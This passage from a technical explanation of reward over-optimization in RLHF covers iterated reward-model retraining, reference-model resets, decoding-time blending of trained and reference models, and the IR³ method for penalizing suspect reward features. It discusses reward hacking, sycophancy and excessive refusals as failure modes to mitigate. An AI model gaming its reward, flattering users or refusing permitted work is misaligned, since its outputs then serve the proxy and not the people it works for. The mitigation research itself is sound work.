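Gao and colleagues' calculation, described earlier, suggested that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model in rounds would move the peak further out. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, which found that such rounds reduced over-optimization, but by less each time.

New labels from the same raters will carry the same bias. But in each round the team can measure that bias again on the model's current answers, and change raters or correct the labels before continuing.

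Resetting the reference model between rounds needs no new labels. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares these resets with keeping the original reference model and dividing β by the round number. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but resets worked better. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the model close to answers on which the reward model has already worked well. Longer rounds gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence.

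### Changing the strength after training

A team that has trained too hard can weaken the result by blending the trained model with the reference model, as described earlier. For each possible next token, the system combines the two models' scores:

(1 − λ) × reference model's score + λ × trained model's score

In the exact solution, a mixing weight of λ is equivalent to training with a coefficient of β/λ, though mixing token by token only approximates this. If a team trained at β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.5 imitates β = 0.2. The team can try several values of λ on questions with known answers, then retrain once with the coefficient β/λ for the best one. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* showed experimentally that this is an efficient way to find promising coefficients. A team can also use different weights for different users or tasks.

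Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, according to *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), which proposes building the same control into a single model. Setting λ above 1 imitates stronger training than the model received.

Mixing weakens both the bias and the useful learning. In the earlier example, a length bonus of 0.5 multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 148 at β = 0.1. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces that factor to 12, but also halves the log odds that the model learned from real differences in quality. At λ = 1.5, the factor would be about 1,800.

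In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the harmful part of training's effect. They compare answers from before and after training to work out what the training rewarded, then split that reward into separate features. They treat a feature as suspect if it contributes unusually strongly to the scores of known bad answers. They then train the model further on the remaining features, with a penalty that rises whenever the suspect ones contribute more than a set limit. The penalty resembles the adaptive KL controller, but it responds to the suspect features instead of the total drift.

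When given one bad and one normal answer, the detector ranked the bad one as more suspect 86 to 91% of the time. A rule based on the proxy reward did so 58 to 79% of the time. The repaired models kept their other abilities to within 3%. Beigi and colleagues tested the method on length bias, excessive refusals and an artificial case of over-optimization. To use it against sycophancy, a team would first need a set of answers it already knew were sycophantic.
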